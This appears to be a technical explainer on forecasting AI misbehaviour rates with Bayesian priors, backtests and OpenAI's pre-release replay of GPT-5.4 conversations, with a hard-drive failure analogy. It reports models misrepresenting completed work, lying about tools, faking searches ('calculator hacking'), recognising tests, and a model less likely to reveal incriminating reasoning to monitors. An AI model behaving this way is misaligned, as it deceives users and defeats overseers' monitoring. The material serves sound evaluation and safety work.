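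With ten per cent doubt about the improvement, the expected rate can't fall below 8.6 per 100,000, the tenth percentile of the old distribution, because the doubt may apply precisely when the old system was at its best. Littlewood and colleagues show that this lower limit disappears if the old system has a large enough chance of being free of faults. Such a chance is sometimes plausible for simple protection software, but few people would claim it for a chatbot.

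They also say that their numbers are illustrations, and know of no case in which anyone has put a figure on *c*. The GPT-5 series gives a rough idea for chatbots. In Williams and colleagues' data on nine types of disallowed content, the measured rate fell or stayed the same in 13 of the 27 steps from one model to the next. Those steps are not independent, and sampling error affects some, but they suggest a *c* nearer 50% than 90% for a developer with no evidence beyond the intention to improve. The floor would then be about the median of the old distribution, so no number of clean tests could support a claim that the new system is much safer. A specific reason to expect improvement, such as a filter that can only block replies, would justify a higher *c*.

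A longer clean record for the old system can increase the testing the new one needs. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, considered a self-driving car moving from one city to another with similar or easier conditions. As the fatality-free mileage in the old city grew, the mileage needed in the new one fell at first, in some cases to zero, and then rose without limit. The rise occurs because the stated beliefs never rule out a car that is excellent in the old city and poor in the new one, and an extremely good old record makes most of the alternatives to such a car improbable.

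These results also assume that the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that this assumption can make such assessments extremely optimistic.

### A prior worth two observations

In November 2026 a study tested a very light prior on AI systems. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, entered a competition to predict whether a given AI system would succeed on the items of a benchmark, after seeing between 0 and 31 of its results there. They took an average success rate, *m*, from 17.7 million public test results and gave it the weight of two observations. After *s* successes in *n* revealed results, their prediction is

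(2m + s)/(2 + n)

The prior's share is 2/(2 + n), which falls to 6% at 31 results.

The competition used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The entry scored 0.188 averaged over the different numbers of revealed results, 24.6% better than always predicting 50%. On a public set of 79 system-benchmark pairs, the score improved from 0.253 with no results revealed to 0.174 with 31 revealed.

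Nearly all of the improvement came from the new results. With none revealed, the prediction was slightly worse than always predicting 50%. Replacing the public average with a flat 50% slightly improved the overall score on the public set, from 0.2003 to 0.1996. Giving the public average more weight worsened the score to 0.209 at a weight of 8 observations and 0.229 at 32.

This is weak evidence against past records in general. For 46 of the 79 pairings, the method had too little data on the model and used an average over all models instead, which was close to 50%. The record also mixed very different benchmarks. When success rates can lie almost anywhere between 0 and 100%, τ is large and two results provide as much information as the whole record. Ergun and colleagues also tuned the method on the same public set, and they didn't measure the coverage of its intervals.

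*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) gives an example at the other extreme. It compares two simulated models on three tasks, the smallest with 200 questions, using priors worth about 4,000 observations for each task. The interval for the difference correctly showed that one model was better, while a bootstrap interval was inconclusive. But the priors already favoured the better model, and on the smallest task the test results had a weight of under 5%. If the priors had favoured the wrong model, 200 questions could hardly have corrected them.

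A developer forecasting rare failures shouldn't copy either figure. At a rate of 20 failures per 100,000 uses, two observations would be expected to contain 0.0004 failures. With a prior worth so little, the estimate after 18 failures in 50,000 uses would be 36 per 100,000, as if there were no past record. The gamma prior is worth far more uses, 20,000, but they contain only four failures, which 20 real failures would easily outweigh.

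## Checking intervals against what happened

Every method so far depends on judgements that may be wrong, such as the choice of reference class, the estimate of the between-system spread or the weight on a prior. Forecasters can check all these judgements at once with a *backtest*, in which they make a forecast using only the data available at an earlier date and compare it with what happened next.

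### Running a backtest

A developer can check a forecast for the next release as follows:

1. Before anyone sees the outcome, record the interval, its stated level and the exact quantity it is for.
2. Freeze the definition of a failure, the grader and its instructions, the way testers will sample uses, and the dates between which they will do so.
3. After the release, wait until that period ends and measure the rate with the frozen grader.
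4. Record whether the interval contained the measured rate, on which side it missed, and how wide it was.
5. Repeat this for every later release, and keep the failed forecasts in the record.

Developers keep improving their graders, so the grader used for the forecast must be frozen and used again for the outcome. If it changes, nobody can tell whether a miss came from the new system or the new grader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says its scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier system cards, because policies, graders and datasets change over time. The interval must also allow for sampling error in the new measurement, or it will miss too often.

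A developer with a long record can start checking its intervals right away by forecasting each past release from the ones before it, as the calculation for nine types of content did for GPT-5.4. But an analyst who already knows how a release turned out may unintentionally choose a reference class that would have predicted it.

Release decisions can also distort the results. If a developer holds back candidates with high forecast failure rates, the ones it releases will include some whose forecasts were too low by chance. Observed rates among the released systems will then tend to exceed the forecasts, even if the method is unbiased across all candidates.

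Each new system counts as one trial, however many uses it has. The 700,000 conversations sampled from GPT-5.4 precisely measure that model's failure rates, but they provide only one example of how far a new model departs from its forecast. Measuring 20 types of failure in one model doesn't provide 20 trials either, because their rates tend to rise and fall together.

Ten releases are too few to show that a method's 95% intervals contain the outcome 95% of the time. A method with true coverage of 95% has a 91% chance of containing the outcome in at least nine of ten releases, but a method with 80% coverage still has a 38% chance. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with coverage as low as 74%. To show at the 95% level that coverage is at least 95%, a developer would need 59 releases in a row without a miss. That would take more than ten years at OpenAI's recent pace, and a method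 with exactly 95% coverage would have only a 5% chance of such a run.

Checking narrower intervals as well makes better use of a short record. If a forecaster assumes half the true spread, the 95% intervals contain 67% of outcomes and the 50% intervals contain only 26%. The shortfall shows up sooner in the 50% intervals than in the 95% intervals.

Width matters too, since an interval from 0 to 100% contains every possible rate. A common score for 95% intervals adds the interval's width to 40 times the distance by which the outcome fell outside it, where 40 is 2 divided by the 5% chance of error. Lower scores are better. On the log scale, the pooled interval for hateful content, 19 to 26 per 100,000, scores 16.5 because GPT-5.4's rate of 39.0 was well above it. The prediction interval of 1 to 407 contained the rate but scores 6.0 because it is so wide. The interval of 7 to 56, which used a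 spread borrowed from other types of content, also contained the rate and scores 2.1. One outcome isn't enough to rank the three methods, but average scores over many releases could be.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour by replaying old conversations. They took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a user message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. An automated grader labelled the replies for 20 types of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's result. The forecast for each type was the share of replies with that label. The same grader then labelled real GPT-5.4 replies from the second and third weeks after release.

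The team compared replay with two simpler forecasts. One assumed no change from GPT-5.2's rates. The other used OpenAI's existing test of adversarial prompts, which are real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. The team converted the test scores into rates by fitting a line to the scores and observed rates of three earlier models. They could make this second comparison for only nine types of content.

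The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team first looked at the outcomes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, simply calls the new forecasts pre-registered.

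After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes that had both favoured replay. A calculation error had weakened the adversarial-prompt forecasts. Someone had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. The table shows the corrected rates per 100,000 replies, with the largest underestimates first.

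| Type of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 observed | GPT-5.4 forecast by replay | GPT-5.4 observed | Observed ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
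| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Other sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 0.95 |
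| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 0.92 |
| Stating that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.81 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 0.78 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 0.73 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 0.69 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.67 |

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast from replay was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the observed rate was 35.2.

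Replay was better at forecasting whether a rate would rise or fall. The team made the same kind of forecast in retrospect for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Across the three releases, 13 of the rates that could be compared with adversarial prompts changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay got the direction right for 12 of them (92%), and adversarial prompts did for seven (54%). The team forecast the direction by comparing the new model's replayed rate with the old model's, so any error common to both replays cancelled out.

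The gap is less decisive than it looks. Three of the six errors for adversarial prompts were about extremism, where the test found no failures in any model and the team counted the tie as wrong. Without extremism, the score is nine out of ten against seven out of ten for adversarial prompts. The cases come from only three new models, and the outcomes for two of them were already known when the team made the forecasts.

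The forecast that assumed no change was harder for replay to beat. The registered score measured how improbable each forecast made the observed count, averaged over all 20 types. Replay scored better on 11 of the 20 types but not on average, because its losses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its gains on those 11. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to replay would have a 66% chance of occurring (p = 0.66).

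Replay scored better than adversarial prompts on six of nine types (p = 0.047). The p-value was 0.13 for the forecasts registered before the release and 0.006 for the April forecasts before the corrections. Williams and colleagues say that the final figure of 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because they corrected the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

Replay came closer than the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. The first result matters because approvers most need to know about large changes in advance. But the no-change forecast is bound to do badly on rates that changed a lot, and nobody knows which rates those are until after the release, so an approver who sees replay forecast a big rise still has to decide whether to believe it.

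The team also ran an automated audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations to look for kinds of misbehaviour it had not yet defined, and found none. This rules out, at the 95% level, a new kind with a rate above about 3 per 100,000, assuming that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times in the sample and that there were no more than ten new kinds to find. The first assumption is strong. The main evidence for it is that an audit of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, but that behaviour was fairly common.

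### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because the artificial environment differs from the real service, or because users send the new model different messages. After the release, Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The total error is the product of two ratios:

observed ÷ forecast = (observed ÷ replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations ÷ forecast)

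Only the environment differs in the first ratio, since the conversations come from the same release, and only the conversations differ in the second. The two effects can partly cancel, for example when the environment makes the forecast too low by a factor of three and the older conversations make it too high by a factor of two.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and says it has since fixed this. The fix may make later forecasts more accurate, but the team can check this only with a new release. The second ratio could also grow if a new model attracted different users or gained new tools.

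Replay is harder still for agents, whose next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the forecast is meant to prevent, so the team used another AI model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. For each task, they gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could also use the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to the network.

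OpenAI has since used this kind of simulation on newer models. The GPT-6 Astra system card reports that the model received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. To check how well this result works as a forecast, OpenAI would have to count the same flags in real use.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

Williams and colleagues also checked whether replay avoids the problem of models that recognise a test and behave better in it. They used three measures with GPT-5.2:

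- A separate copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it was a test. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of traditional tests.
- A monitor looked for statements in the model's written reasoning that someone was testing its alignment. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in between 1.2% and 27% of samples from traditional alignment tests.
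- Another monitor looked for any reasoning about oversight or grading. It found this in 0.12% of real conversations and in between 0.8% and 76% of traditional test samples.

On all three measures, the rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones, so replay seems much less prone to this problem than traditional tests. But the last two measures work only if the model writes down what it is thinking. The GPT-6 Astra card reports that this newer model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so a low count for Astra would be less reassuring.

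### Rates that move within a release

Weekly rates in Williams and colleagues' data typically changed more within a deployment than between models, but the reverse was true for the most changeable types of misbehaviour. Sampling error must explain some of the change within a deployment, along with changes to system prompts. The sample of 200,000 conversations with GPT-5 averages about 14,000 a week over its 14 weeks. At a rate of 11.4 per 100,000, a week's sample would contain only one or two hateful replies.

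A forecaster should still account for change between periods. The outcome for GPT-5.4 covers two weeks in March 2026, so a forecast that was right for those weeks could be wrong for May. An interval for a shorter or later period has to include the spread between periods as well as the spread between systems. The record should include the date of every measurement. Williams and colleagues conclude that replaying only the most recent conversations might have worked better than sampling the whole previous deployment.

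### Turning past errors into an interval

All these forecasts were single numbers. A forecast of 25.1 hateful replies per 100,000 doesn't tell an approver whether to be surprised by 39.0, but the errors of earlier forecasts do. The calculation resembles the one for past failure rates:

1. For each past forecast, take the logarithm of the observed rate divided by the forecast.
2. Find the mean and the standard deviation *s* of these *n* errors.
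3. Multiply the new forecast by exp(mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)).

The retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 give 18 errors across nine types of content. Their mean is 0.32, so observed rates were typically about 38% higher than forecast. Their standard deviation, *s*, is 0.59. With 17 degrees of freedom, *t* is 2.11, and the 95% prediction interval runs from 0.38 to 5.0 times the forecast. For hateful content in GPT-5.4, the interval is 9.5 to 125 per 100,000. Its middle is 35, which is closer to the observed 39.0 than the original forecast was.

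Intervals built with the same factors contain GPT-5.4's observed rate for 19 of the 20 types of misbehaviour, all except calculator hacking, but this is again the result of a single release. The 18 past errors come from only two releases, so 17 degrees of freedom is too many and the intervals should be wider. It would be safer to wait for errors from several more releases and treat each release as one observation. If a developer changes the replay software, as OpenAI did, the old errors may no longer be a good guide to new ones.

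The width of such an interval also shows how much a forecasting method adds. If we leave out extremism, which has tiny counts, the replay errors for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 have a standard deviation of 0.60, compared with 0.62 for the errors from assuming no change. For the remaining types of content, replay would have barely narrowed the interval.

Outsiders can use the same approach without access to private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models continue about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. They used the results to forecast the rates of 19 types of misbehaviour, and 95% of the forecasts were within 1.04 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 11) of the rates in real use. An auditor could therefore divide and multiply a new forecast by 11 to get a rough 95%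 prediction interval.

That factor would fit some types of failure badly, because the errors for the six types most relevant to agents were about 37 times as large as those for the rest. An interval built from all the errors together would be too narrow for lying about tools and too wide for harassment. It would probably also do worse on a sixth model than on the five that supplied the errors.

### Thirteen years of hard drives

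No AI developer has released enough comparable systems for a convincing backtest, but the backup company Backblaze has used many models of hard drive. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026* (Amer and Long, 2026) covers 504,624 drives of 99 models, and 31,881 of those drives failed. A drive model corresponds to an AI system, and a drive running for a year corresponds to one use of that system.

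Amer and Long fitted several statistical models to the data up to the end of each year, then forecast the number of failures for each drive model in the following year. They did this for nine successive years, the last only a half-year, producing 410 forecasts. They used the actual number of drives running in each test year, so the backtest measures how well they predicted failure rates, not how well they predicted Backblaze's purchases. They also consulted data from these years while developing their methods, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

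Their simplest version gave each drive model its own failure rate, which depended on the drives' age but otherwise stayed the same from year to year. The table compares it with a version that allowed for good and bad years.

| Drive models | Forecasts | Coverage of 95% intervals, fixed rates | Coverage, with good and bad years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established, at least 20 past failures | 169 | 44% | 92% |
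| Established, fewer than 20 past failures | 194 | 95% | 99% |
| New | 47 | 96% | 96% |

Coverage was worst for the drive models with the most data. Thousands of drives gave a precise estimate of each model's average rate, so the intervals were narrow, but the rate in a particular year could be well above or below that average. Ignoring this variation between years is the same mistake as ignoring the variation between AI systems by pooling their replies.

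### Shared shocks

The fix was to multiply each drive model's usual failure rate by two more factors. The first applies to the whole fleet and changes from year to year. The second, which Amer and Long call a *shock*, applies to all drives of one model in one year and averages 1. Because those drives share the same shock, having more of them does not average it out.

Suppose a forecaster expects *m* failures. If drives fail independently at a known rate, the standard deviation of the count is about √m. A shared shock with standard deviation *c* increases it to

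√(m + c²m²)

With 1,000 expected failures and a *c* of 0.27, Amer and Long's figure for a group of that size, the standard deviation rises from 32 to 272. The first term under the root is the variance from chance among individual drives, and the second is the variance from the shock. The shock accounts for almost all of the total in a large group but very little in a small one, which is why coverage was already good for drive models with few failures.

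The repaired intervals for the well-observed drive models had a median width of 2.2 times the expected count, up from 0.6 times. The change was even larger for the fleet as a whole. The interval for total failures contained the outcome in two of nine years with fixed rates and in eight of nine with shocks. Amer and Long note that nine years are too few to distinguish a 95% interval from a 90% one.

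For new drive models, the forecasts used the manufacturer, the capacity, the year of introduction and whether the drive contained helium. The different versions predicted totals of 676 to 873 failures, which is 5.4 to 6.9 times the actual 126. Including shared shocks did not correct this. Even so, 96% of the intervals contained the actual count, because they were about four times as wide as the expected count. Most new models had too few drives in their first year for a narrow interval anyway.

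Two Seagate drive models introduced in 2020 accounted for most of that error. A simpler version of the forecast predicted 769 failures, 587 of them in these two models. There were actually 126 failures, 43 of them in these models. Even 47 new products can therefore provide much less information than 47 independent trials.

The structure of the shocks carries over to AI systems, but their size doesn't. A new system prompt or a newly popular way around a safeguard affects all of a chatbot's users at once, as a shock affects all drives of one model. A change in the company's monitoring or user base can affect all its systems together, as the fleet-wide factor affects all drives. But drives wear out and never receive new system prompts, and their users don't learn how to make them fail. Someone forecasting next month's failures for an established chatbot should therefore estimate the spread between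 months from the chatbot's own history and add it to the chance variation in the count.

The result for new drive models is the most relevant to an untested AI system. Amer and Long had dozens of earlier models to work from and facts about each new one, yet their central forecasts were several times too high. A developer with four past systems has no reason to expect a more accurate forecast, and should keep the interval wide until it has results from the new system.

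### Signs of a bad interval

Misses that all fall on one side suggest a biased forecast, and widening the interval would only hide the bias. In OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4, all nine errors larger than a factor of 1.5 were underestimates, which are the dangerous kind for an approver. The repaired intervals for well-observed hard drives show a milder version of this pattern, with about 8% of outcomes above the upper limit and none below the lower one. When the record is short, it helps to check which side of the interval's middle every outcome falls on, not only the misses. If the middle is unbiased, nine or more of ten releases will fall on the same side only about 2% of the time. The remedy for bias is to shift the forecast, as the calculation with past replay errors does.

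Misses can also cluster at major changes. Suppose a developer's intervals contained the observed failure rate for all 18 minor updates but missed it for both releases that introduced a new generation of models. The overall coverage of 90% looks acceptable, but the intervals failed in the two cases most like the next new generation. If two misses fell at random among the 20 releases, the chance of them falling on those two would be 1 in 190. The developer should report coverage separately for updates and new generations, and base the forecast for a new generation on the spread between generations.

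An interval can also achieve its coverage only because it is too wide to be useful. One version of the hard-drive forecasts had 94% coverage for well-observed models even though it predicted 37% too many failures, because its intervals were wide enough to include the actual results anyway. An approver can check for this before the release by asking which outcomes would change the decision. For example, if the ceiling is 100 hateful replies per 100,000, the interval of 1 to 407 is too wide to settle the decision.
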